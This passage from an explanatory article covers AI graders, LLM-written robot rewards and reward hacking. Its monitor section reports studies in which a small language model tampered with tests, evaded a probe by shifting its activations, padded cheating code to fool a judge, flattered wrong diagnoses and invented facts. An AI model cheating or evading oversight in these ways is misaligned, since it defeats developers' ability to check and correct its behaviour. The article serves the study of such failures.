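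The set-up was easier than a real workshop would be. For the three arm tasks, the researchers made the arm transparent in the images so that the model could focus on the object, and the policies received exact measurements from the simulator. A single image also can't show how fast or how gently something moved. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) therefore compares short sequences, using the first, middle and last frame of each.

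### Scoring real robots against a rubric

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 image models as graders of real robots. (This is a different Lee from the Reward Design Agent's.) The grader receives the instruction and a video of one attempt, and scores the final state from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 2 means a small one, 3 means good progress but with a major requirement or several requirements missed, 4 means one minor requirement missed, and 5 means everything is right.

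Public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes, and a grader can't learn to recognise failure from successes alone. RoboReward therefore made failures out of successful videos by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot has made some progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, but none if it was to clean the pot. RoboReward also cut videos short, so that the robot appears to stop halfway, and took natural failures from RoboArena, a collection of trials that people had scored. A person then checked each of the 2,831 test examples.

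The table shows the average distance between a grader's score and the correct one, in points on the five-point scale.

| Grader | Whole test | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

RoboReward 8B is the open model Qwen3-VL 8B, trained further on about 45,000 scored episodes. The training data included artificial failures. When the team left these out while training a smaller version, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

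GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because the team had used it to filter the examples and the human checkers saw its reasons beside each video. On RoboArena, where people had assigned the scores, the ordinary Qwen model did slightly better. Errors also varied widely around the averages. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one laboratory's recordings and 1.37 on another's. The newest models in the test date from December 2025, so current models may do better.

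The team then used three graders to train a real robot arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel and pull out a drawer.

| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so RoboReward and the person are only five trials apart on the monkey and two on the drawer. The gap between the two models is harder to attribute to chance. They differ by a quarter of a point on the benchmark, but the arm learned to move the monkey half the time when trained with one and learned almost nothing with the other.

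Some of Gemini's mistakes would be obvious to a person. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When asked to describe the video of the shut drawer, it said that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled, apparently because it recognised the scene and filled in the usual ending.

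### What a small error rate does early in training

Average error on a benchmark weights overly high and overly low scores equally, but they affect training differently because failures vastly outnumber successes at the start.

Suppose a grader passes 95% of true successes and 5% of failures, and the learner truly succeeds in 2% of its episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes, 20 are successes, and the grader rewards 19 of them. It also rewards 49 of the 980 failures. That makes 68 rewarded episodes, and 49/68, or about 72%, are failures. With a true success rate p, the share is

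failures among rewarded = 0.05(1 − p) / (0.05(1 − p) + 0.95p)

| True success rate | Rewarded successes per 1,000 | Rewarded failures per 1,000 | Failures among rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 90% | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |

The grader is equally good in every row. As the learner succeeds more often, a smaller share of the rewards goes to failures, because there are fewer failures to misjudge. The RoboReward arm began with success rates of 5% and 10%, at which this grader would give half and a third of its rewards, respectively, to failures.

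The damage from this depends on which failures are rewarded. If the mistakes are random, a successful episode is still 19 times as likely to be rewarded as a failed one. Learning is noisier, but the learner still improves. Even a learner that only copied the rewarded episodes would raise its success rate from 2% to about 28%.

The outcome is very different if the 49 failures are all alike, for example if the robot holds the monkey above the towel in each one and the grader always passes it. The learner then receives 49 rewards for hovering and 19 for placing. Hovering is also rewarded every time, while placing is rewarded only 95% of the time. Training will therefore produce more hovering, and the grader's false-pass rate will climb from 5% towards 100%. An error rate measured before training can't predict this, because it depends on the mix of failures the learner was producing at the time.

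Precision, the share of rewarded episodes that really succeeded, therefore matters most at the beginning, when true successes are too rare to compete with a trick that fools the grader. A strict grader is worth using at that stage, even if it misses some successes. In the 2% case, passing every true success instead of 95% would only lower the share of failures among rewarded episodes from 72% to 71%. Cutting false passes from 5% to 1% would lower it to 34%. A grader that passes only 1% of failures but misses 30% of successes would still lower it to 41%. Once the learner succeeds 90% of the time, however, that grader would deny a reward to 270 successful attempts out of every 1,000 attempts made.

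One could also run the grader twice and reward only the episodes that pass both times. If the two verdicts were independent, only 12% of the rewarded episodes would be failures. But the same model will tend to make the same mistake on the same video, so a second camera or a different model would probably help more.

### Rewarding progress

A single mistake does less harm when the grader gives partial credit. Before building their benchmark, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained image models to grade three simulated tasks in different ways. Learners did nearly as well as those with the true reward when the grader predicted progress, either as a continuous number or in five steps, but clearly worse when it predicted only success or failure.

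Progress is harder to judge than success. It depends on what has already happened, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. For example, a half-open drawer looks the same whether the robot is opening or closing it. Some models therefore use the whole attempt so far to estimate how much of the task is done. Others compare the views before and after an action and estimate only the change in progress. This is easier, but small errors add up over a long task.

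In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train one model on both progress and comparisons. For a successful demonstration, they assume that progress grows evenly with time, so frame t of T gets the label t/T. With eight frames, the second gets 0.25 and the sixth 0.75. This assumption is rough, because the labels keep rising even while the demonstrator pauses, but it produces labels without human work.

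Failed attempts have no progress labels, since nobody knows how far the robot got at each moment. Liang and colleagues use failures in comparisons instead. They train the model on pairs of videos to rank a success above a failure, a video that matches the instruction above one that shows another task, and a normal video above one that runs partly backwards. The reversed videos also get falling progress labels, which teach the model that a robot can undo its own work. They cut every video to eight frames so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

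Robometer's training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failures. Robometer ordered attempts by quality 14% better on average than the best earlier models, as measured by rank correlation, and was 32% better in relative terms at telling successful from flawed attempts. Liang and colleagues also report that robots trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best competing method. These results come from the model's own developers, and a ratio can look large when the competitor rarely succeeds. Robometer also judges only behavior it has already observed. *FIERCE* (2026), which combines progress feedback with failure prediction, points out that learning from failed attempts differs from predicting whether a proposed action will lead to one.

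A progress estimate also needs a safe way to turn into reward. Paying the learner its current progress at every step would repeat the mistake from Booth and colleagues' grid world, where the agent could drink forever. A robot that waits at 90% for a hundred steps would collect 90 points, and finishing the task might only end its income. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, pay for changes in progress instead:

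reward = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) + bonus for success

Φ is the progress estimate. If the discount factor γ is close to 1, opening the drawer from 0.2 to 0.5 earns about 0.3, and closing it again costs about 0.3. Going back and forth earns nothing. Over a whole episode of T steps, the intermediate values cancel, and the discounted progress payments add up to

γᵀ · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

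It follows that the best policy with these progress rewards is also the best policy with the success bonus alone. In episodes that end, this is strictly true only if the final state's progress is counted as zero. A bad progress estimate can slow learning, but it can't change which behaviour is best. This result doesn't protect against a faulty success check, because the bonus defines the goal.

In this method, GPT-4o splits the task into subtasks and writes Φ as code from the simulator's variables, all in one interaction and without watching the robot. On two difficult simulated tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the method succeeded close to 100% of the time, while competing methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. Like all reward code, it is limited by its need for those variables.

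### Letting a model choose the tasks

A language model can set the learner's tasks as well as grade its attempts. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes a system in which Gemini, Google's family of models, does both. The learner is also a Gemini model, a small one that the team trained to play 3D video games. It sees the screen and presses keys like a human player, with no access to the game's internal data.

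The loop runs inside a live game. One Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current situation and gives the learner an instruction that it can probably carry out from there. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers whether the learner completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The learner then trains on its own scored attempts and attempts more tasks.

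The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the learner had never trained on. To study the grading alone, they began with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At first the learner reached 50 points on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it reached 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. But the same Gemini grader supplied both the scores and the reward, so some of the rise could reflect the grader's biases.

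A later test gives better evidence because its main result, a shelter built in the game, doesn't depend on Gemini's scoring. This time the task setter chose the training tasks, and afterwards a person instructed the learner step by step through the game's sequence of buildings and tools. The learner got much further than the version without this training and built a shelter within an hour. The team also trained the learner in photorealistic city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. Its scores rose on nearly all of the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes that it had not practised in, though Gemini again did the scoring.

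The training still relied heavily on people. Most of the learner's original training data were recordings of human play. Contractors suggested many of the tasks for an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, and the team wrote programs to check them. The team also adjusted the rubric until the grader's scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of attempts in a small sample. They picked the games and told the task setter to focus on skills that help a player advance, such as crafting and building.

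Gemini could supervise this training even though it could not play well itself. Gemini Pro, without training on gameplay, completed only 7% of the tasks in the training games. Recognising that a campfire has gone out is easier than finding the campfire and pressing the right keys.

A good task setter has to avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard. If every attempt fails, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce, as with the sparse reward for the cube, and the same goes for a task on which every attempt succeeds. For a task with success rate p and a reward of 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is

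p(1 − p)

The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.02 at 2%. Tasks with success rates near 50% therefore give the algorithm the most contrast between successes and failures.

A task that depends on luck can stay at a 50% success rate forever, so it helps to check whether the learner is improving as well as how often it succeeds. SIMA 2's task setter can use the learner's evaluation results to return to weak skills, and it can follow performance during an episode to find tasks likely to bring further improvement. In the game ASKA, the learner struggled with a crafting menu unlike those in its earlier games, and the task setter kept assigning practice with the menu until the learner could use it.

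Choosing suitable tasks depends on accurate grading. With the 95%/5% grader from the example above, an impossible task appears to have a 5% success rate, and a task the learner can do 2% of the time appears to have a 6.8% success rate. Telling the two apart would take several hundred attempts. If the grader consistently passes a particular kind of failure, the task setter may also treat the skill as mastered and move on.

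### Grading text

When the learner is a language model, an episode can be a single answer to a question, and for most questions no program can compute how good the answer is. Developers first had people compare pairs of answers. They trained a reward model to predict those people's choices, much like the reward network in RL-VLM-F, and trained the language model on the reward model's scores.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, used a language model to make some of these comparisons by following a list of written principles. Others have since used AI judges for all of them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that human ratings already simplify what people value, and that with an AI judge, the learner trains on a model's approximation of those values, including the judge's blind spots and stylistic biases.

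In both cases, the developers usually limit how far the learner may drift from the model it started as. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL(learner, original model)

KL measures how differently the two models distribute their answers, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The learner can find unusual answers that the judge overrates if β is small, but it can hardly improve if β is large.

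A rubric makes the judge's criteria explicit. For a question about a headache, it might give three points for naming the symptoms that need a doctor, two for asking about current medication and one for plain language. The grader checks each item and adds up the points. Rubrics work well when an expert can list what a good answer contains. Comparing two versions is more suitable for a poem, because people may recognise the better one without being able to explain why. For computer code and mathematics, a test or a known answer is usually safer than either method, although a guess with invented reasoning can score as well as a sound derivation.

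AI judges tend to favour long answers, tidy formatting, politeness, a confident tone and agreement with the user. Some of these go along with quality in ordinary writing, but they are easier for the learner to produce than quality itself. Rubrics leave less room for these biases, but Wang, Tian and colleagues list rubric grading as one of the settings where learners exploit the judge, for example by satisfying the items it checks and hiding errors elsewhere. If a rubric gives two points for mentioning medication, the learner could earn them with one empty sentence.

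Developers can test a judge by comparing its choices with people's, but a single agreement figure can mislead in the same way as the robot grader's error rate. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 90 out of 100 pairs. Ten unrelated disagreements mostly add noise, but if the judge chose the longer answer in all ten, the learner can raise its reward by padding its answers. The figure also applies only to answers like those in the sample, and strong training pushes the learner towards answers that were rare or absent there. Developers therefore need to repeat the comparison with people's choices during training, using the learner's latest and highest-scoring answers.

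## Finding and repairing a reward that teaches the wrong thing

Comparing a judge's decisions with people's can show that something is wrong, but it rarely shows what to change. Reward code is easier to repair because a developer can watch what the learner does and look for the line that rewards it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat the whole job as debugging in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to write reward functions for nine grid-world tasks and four simulated robot tasks, and studied how the functions failed.

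The main example is DoorKey, in which the learner has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The benchmark gives a reward only for reaching the goal. On the larger 8×8 grid, a learner trained on this reward alone succeeded in 2.3% of episodes, so the language model had to add bonuses for the intermediate steps.

### Two common faults

The team labelled 49 reward functions that had gone through revision. In 23 of them, the main fault was a bonus that the learner could collect at every step, which outweighed the reward for the goal. Another 17 contained mistakes about the environment. Some confused the numbers that stand for actions, for example by treating "turn left" as a compass direction, and others used variables that didn't exist. The remaining nine were mixed or rare cases, including one whose bonuses were too small to matter.

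Misreadings were more common in the grid worlds, and repeated bonuses were more common in the robot tasks. The sample leaves out functions that needed no revision, so it doesn't show how often a first attempt fails. The researchers assigned the labels themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the same functions independently, and its labels matched theirs on 35 of the 49.

A misreading is easy to overlook because the program may still run. The published reward functions get an empty value when they look up a variable by the wrong name, so the learner would never receive a bonus tied to a made-up variable. A repeated bonus is easier to spot. One function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the learner walked in circles collecting it, with a success rate of about 5%.

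### How a small bonus beats the goal

Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, holding the key earns 0.02 per step, and the learner picks up the key at step 10. It can reach the goal at step 40 or stand still with the key until the time limit at step 200.

| Bonus for the key | Finish at step 40 | Wait until step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 per step | 30 × 0.02 + 1 = 1.6 | 190 × 0.02 = 3.8 |
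| 0.2, paid once | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | 0.2 |

With the repeated bonus, waiting earns more than twice as much reward as finishing. Replacing it with a single bonus of 0.2 makes finishing earn more. Even a small repeated bonus can outweigh the goal reward of 1, because waiting adds 160 steps on which to collect it. Any bonus above 1/160, or about 0.006 per step, makes waiting the better choice.

Discounting later rewards narrows the gap, but waiting is still worth more than finishing. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang, Tang and colleagues used, finishing is worth 1.14 and waiting 1.53. With the single bonus, finishing is worth 0.85 and waiting 0.18.

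### Bonuses that cancel out

A single bonus can still mislead the learner. Suppose the door is already open, so the learner can reach the goal at step 20 without the key, for a discounted reward of 0.82. Fetching the key first delays the goal until step 40, but the bonus brings the discounted total to 0.85, so the learner does best by taking an unnecessary detour.

Potential-based shaping prevents this. It is the general form of the progress reward that Zhang, Gao and colleagues used. Φ(s) can be any number the designer assigns to a state s, called its potential, and not only an estimate of progress:

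F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the key example, suppose the potential is 0.2 while the learner holds the key and 0 at all other times, including after the episode ends. Picking up the key then adds 0.198 to the reward, each further step with the key subtracts 0.002, and the end of the episode subtracts 0.2. After discounting, these amounts add up to exactly zero whatever the learner does in between. The detour is now worth 0.67, and the short route is still worth 0.82.

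Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a potential-based reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Language models' one-time bonuses come close to this form. Wang, Tang and colleagues explain that such a bonus can be treated as a potential if the state includes a record of the milestones the learner has reached. But the generated code omits the discount correction and sometimes adds penalties that don't fit the formula, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

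### Short test runs and automatic warnings

To find faults before a full training run, the team trains a new learner for 500 episodes under each reward function. If this run reaches 95% success, the function is good enough. Otherwise, a program compares the results with fixed thresholds and passes any warnings to the language model, along with the old code, the success rate and the average reward. The model can revise the function up to three times, and a new learner then trains for 3,000 episodes under the final version.

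| Warning | Condition in the grid worlds |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Average reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Bonuses too weak | Average reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| No further progress | Success between 10% and 70%, up by less than 5 points, after more than 1,000 episodes |

The waiting learner from the example, with a reward of 3.8 and no successes, would trigger the reward-hacking warning. The stalled-progress warning could not appear in the main experiments because the probe runs were too short.

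The thresholds can also miss or misdiagnose a failure. A learner that earns 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door but never finds the goal averages 0.45, which triggers no warning. If the function pays another 0.1 for exploring the second room, the same learner averages 0.55 and appears to be cheating, although it has made real progress and only failed to find the goal.

False alarms of this kind did occur. When the team switched off the reward-hacking warning on KeyCorridor, a related task, average success rose from 71% to 100%. The researchers conclude that the warning had led the model to change rewards that were working, though the comparison had only three runs on each side. Longer probe runs also helped. Across three tasks, average success after full training was 62% with probes of 300 episodes, 78% with 500 and 96% with 800.

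### How much the repairs achieved

In one published DoorKey log, the first reward function gave 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key in front of a closed door. The probe run reached a 29% success rate. The language model removed the per-step reward and added one for getting further across the grid than before, which raised success to 67%. A larger door reward and a penalty for standing still raised it to 78%, and the full training run ended at 99%.

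The team blames the repeated bonus for the poor start, but the bonus probably distracted the learner without offering more total reward than the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a learner that opened the door at step 30 and finished at step 40 would earn about 1.20, while one that held the key forever would earn at most 1.08.

The table shows average success over ten runs for the two tasks with the largest gains. It includes several controls that separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of simply trying again.

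| Source of the reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |
| Model, one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Model, best of three attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised using scores alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using scores and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using scores, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

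Much of the gain came from the list of common faults, which is the same for every task. The faults are giving bonuses at every step, confusing the action numbers and making bonuses too small. On KeyCorridor, adding this list to the scores raised success by 59 points. The specific warnings added another 10 and 16 points on the two tasks, but with ten runs each, both differences could be due to chance. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by adding three sentences to the prompt.

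Picking the best of three independent attempts also came close to the full method, and the difference could again be due to chance. Extra training doesn't explain the gains. With as many episodes as the full method used in total, single-attempt rewards reached 58% on DoorKey and 55% on KeyCorridor.

The KeyCorridor result is less stable than its average suggests. Half or more of the ten runs reached 100%, but one reached only 19%, and two five-run repeats of the standard method averaged 53% and 55%. Giving the model more information about the environment can also make the reward worse. When the team removed the text messages that describe events in the game, success rose from 55% in one of these repeats to 87%, apparently because some messages reported progress with irrelevant objects and the model rewarded it.

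Results on other tasks improved little or not at all. On a task that required moving a ball out of the way before fetching the key, every method stayed below 1%. In an open layout of four rooms, learners did best with no added reward.

### When there is no success to measure

The reward-hacking warnings did harm on two tasks where a simulated robot has to run or hop forward. These tasks have no finish line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero in every episode, even though the average reward was around 2,000 on one of them. The combination of high reward and no success triggered a false warning every time. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward, and on HalfCheetah the revised functions scored 2,040 on average, compared with 2,190 for a single attempt.

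The team then replaced the success test with one that checks whether the reward falls or stalls during the probe run. The false warnings stopped, but the HalfCheetah score of 2,215 was no clear improvement on a single attempt. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the new version scored 472, while learners with the benchmark's ordinary reward reached 882 when trained for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000.

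The team also trained five learners under each of five reward functions to find out what caused the differences in results. The choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation on DoorKey-8×8 and 7% on Hopper, though the Hopper estimate has a wide margin of error. Repairing the reward can improve a learner's results only if the reward is limiting them.

### Whether a reward can be impossible to hack

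Debugging removes the faults that a developer has found. One might hope for a stronger result, a simplified reward that no learner could ever exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the learner trains on. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

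J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is the total discounted reward that a policy earns on average. Moving from π to π′ raises J under the proxy reward but lowers it under the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if the learner may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

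The reason is geometric. A policy's total reward is a sum over situations and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by how often the policy collects it:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F_π(s, a)

F_π(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Each reward function defines a direction in the space of these counts, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction. If the directions of two reward functions differ even slightly, a small step in this space can raise the score on one and lower it on the other. A learner that can adjust its action probabilities freely can take such a step from almost anywhere. Skalse and colleagues show that this still holds among policies that score close to the best on the proxy.

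If the learner has only a finite list of policies, however, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If each policy is a fixed choice of which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together.

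Even the safe proxy becomes hackable when policies can act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with a probability of 60%, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with a probability of 50%. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.6 to 0.5, although the owner would prefer the second, 1.5 to 0.6.

For a particular task, the theorem means that almost no simplified reward can be proved safe. Potential-based shaping is an exception because it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. But "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", as Skalse and colleagues put it. The learner may never find the badly ranked policies, and they may do little harm if it does. With the one-time bonus and a locked door, for example, the best policy is still to finish. The definition also counts harmless cases, in which the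 proxy undervalues an excellent policy that the learner would never have found. A developer therefore has to watch the learner during training to see what it actually does.

### Monitors that watch for cheating

A monitor is a model that checks the learner's attempts during training for signs of cheating. Unlike a grader, it doesn't set the basic reward, but it can lower the reward of a suspicious attempt or remove the attempt so that the learner doesn't train on it.

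*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested monitors on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. In the main experiment, the model solved programming problems, and a loophole let its answers interfere with the tests that scored them. Without a monitor, the model came to rely on the loophole in all ten runs, although nobody had trained or prompted it to cheat.

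The researchers tried two kinds of monitor. A judge is a larger language model (Qwen3 235B in most tests) that reads the learner's answer. A probe is a small classifier that reads the learner's activations, the numbers the network computes while it writes the answer. They set both to flag about 5% of honest answers.

### How accurate a monitor has to be

An answer in this experiment earned 0.5 for code that ran and 3 for passing the tests. The standard penalty for a flagged answer was also 3. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time about both honest and dishonest answers, and an honest attempt solves the problem 35% of the time. The average rewards are then

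cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty pays better, although the monitor misses a tenth of the cheating. More generally, let a be the monitor's accuracy, s the success rate of honest attempts and w the penalty as a multiple of the 3 points for passing. Honest attempts pay more when

a > (1 + w − s) / 2w

With the standard penalty (w = 1) and a 35% success rate, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time. With double the penalty, about 66% is enough. With half the penalty, even a perfect monitor fails, because cheating earns 2.0 and an honest attempt earns 1.55. In the experiments, light penalties failed to reduce cheating.

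Under the formula, easier problems should also help because they raise s. If honest attempts succeed half the time, the standard penalty needs an accuracy of only 75%. Wong and colleagues found less cheating on easier problems, both with and without monitors. Without a monitor, 100% of runs on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easiest.

This calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random. To test how much that matters, the researchers built artificial monitors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing a random share of them. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. With the ordinary probe or judge and the standard penalty, most runs still ended in cheating. Real monitors' mistakes follow a pattern that a learner can exploit, as with the grader that always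 passes a hovering toy monkey.

### How learners came to exploit the monitors

Learners got past the probe in two stages. They began with cheating answers that the probe missed at the start of training. Once cheating was common, their internal activations also shifted, so the probe rated similar answers as less likely to be cheating. This happened even though the learners received only a penalty and no direct information about how the probe worked.

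When the judge monitored them, learners increasingly added explanations and other material that made cheating answers look legitimate. Explanations followed the code in 5% of cheating answers without a monitor and in 29% with the judge. Each of these features was only weakly associated with the judge's mistakes, so none explains the failure alone.

In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A developer who checks the learner with a new judge may therefore miss much of the same cheating.

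More capable judges worked better during training, although all the judges had scored about the same in a test beforehand. With GLM 5.1 as the judge, the learner solved 19.4% of the test problems after training, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

### Penalising flagged answers or removing them

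Penalizing the answers a monitor flags discourages the learner from producing similar ones, including honest answers flagged by mistake. Each penalty also gives the learner some information about what the monitor looks for. Removing flagged answers from training reveals less about the monitor. The removed answers have no effect on the learner, so removing an honest one by mistake only loses some training data. But cheating answers that the monitor misses still earn full reward.

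Wong and colleagues compared removal with a fixed penalty and with a penalty proportional to the monitor's suspicion score. With the probe, removal completely prevented the shift in activations, but some learners still cheated with answers that the probe had misclassified from the start. Removal did not help with the judge.

Stronger penalties reduced cheating but encouraged learners to evade the monitor instead of doing the task. In 40% of the runs with a proportional penalty at double weight, the learner collapsed into giving only wrong answers that produced low probe scores. The researchers therefore recommend removing flagged answers when the monitor is a probe, and using a more capable model when it is a judge. They also advise setting either monitor to flag more answers, although this causes more false alarms.

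They tried these changes, together with easier problems, in two other settings. One was a medical chat in which the learner could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. With the improved probe or judge, the learner did this about as rarely as when it was trained without the faulty incentive. In the other, the learner wrote short biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts. The improved judge cut the cheating rate by 86 percentage points, but the probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the cheating in its own training data but only about 30% of the cheating the learner produced later.

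The loopholes were known in advance, so every answer could be labeled, and the learner was a single small model. Monitors may do worse when the loopholes are unknown or the learner is more capable.

One response is to train the monitor against an opponent before relying on it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a "hacker" model to earn high scores from a reward model without being caught, while an auditor learns to recognise its tricks. The auditor then stays fixed during the real training and scales the reward:

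adjusted reward = R · A^k

R is the original reward, A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and k controls how much a low probability reduces the reward. An answer with a reward of 2 and a 10% chance of being genuine gets 0.2 if k = 1 and 0.02 if k = 2. The formula works as intended only for positive rewards. With the same 10% chance and k = 1, it would raise a reward of −1 to −0.1.

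This auditor reads the activations of the fixed reward model rather than the learner's, so training the learner can change them only by changing the text of its answers. Beigi and colleagues report less flattery, padding and cheating on code than with earlier methods, without a loss of quality. They expect the fixed auditor to stay reliable because the opponent it was trained against tried harder to evade it than an ordinary learner would. Wong and colleagues' monitors also looked reliable before training began, which is a reason to check the auditor in each new setting.

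### Missing limits on force and speed

A learner can score well on its reward and still be unsafe on a real robot, for example by gripping too hard or moving jerkily. There is little published evidence on whether language models tend to leave limits on force and jerkiness out of reward code. In the Eureka experiments, GPT-4 did add penalties for energy use and fast spinning without being specifically asked, although the spin penalty worked backwards.

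In robot planning, a language model lists the steps of a task instead of writing a reward. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (2025) reports that models without clear safety instructions produced quick, efficient plans that often missed important safety details. Reward code could omit such details too, but this is a guess because plans and reward functions are quite different.

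How a search chooses among rewards is a more definite problem. If one reward produces 90% success with violent movements and another produces 85% with gentle ones, Eureka keeps the violent one unless its task metric includes force or smoothness. The humanoid that threw its package to the target shows how this can happen. A model may write a sensible safety term in the first round, and the search may then discard it because it slows the learner down.

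A safety term is supposed to change which policy is best, so potential-based shaping is the wrong form for it. The rewards and penalties that shaping adds cancel out over an episode. A robot penalized for squeezing an object would get the lost reward back when it let go.

An ordinary penalty can change the best policy, but not if incurring the penalty gains more reward than it loses. If crushing the object subtracts 0.3 from the reward and finishing sooner adds 0.4, the best policy is to crush it. A hard limit avoids this trade-off. *ENPIRE* (2026) uses coding agents to train real robots. The agents write the test for success, but separate limits restrict where and how the robot may move. Crossing one of these limits ends the attempt as a failure and triggers an automatic reset, whatever reward the agents have written.

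## Running the training loop on real robots

When a robot hand drops a cube in a simulator, the cube can be put back on the palm by changing a few numbers. With a real hand, someone has to pick the cube up, and the hand can practise only in real time. People therefore used to stand beside the robot to put objects back, judge each attempt and step in before something broke.

### What hardware adds

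In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models up to 12 hours on a two-armed robot to practise each of five tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or standing a cup upright. The models wrote control programs, tried them and revised them. In the final tests, the median attempt with a finished program took 3.8 minutes. At that pace, the robot could make about 190 attempts in 12 hours if resetting the scene took no time, whereas the simulator Isaac Gym runs thousands of attempts at once.

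The models also had to work out how to reset each task, for example by taking the banana back out of the bowl, and these resets determined the starting positions for practice. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into a target position, only 10 of the 64 practice starts that Claude Opus 5 created required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes that a person set up. Practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that point, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded on all ten test scenes, and two succeeded on only four each.

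Hardware also wears out. The robot in SEAR wore through its gripper pads during practice, and worn pads can make a policy perform worse even if its code hasn't changed. Some mistakes during trial and error do more damage, so engineers have to limit the robot's movements and forces before leaving it unattended.

Slow trials make it harder to run enough of them to average out noise. Suppose two policies both succeed 80% of the time and each gets 20 attempts. About a third of the time, their measured success rates will differ by 15 percentage points or more. An engineer or a language model could easily mistake this difference for an improvement.

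### Training in simulation for a real robot

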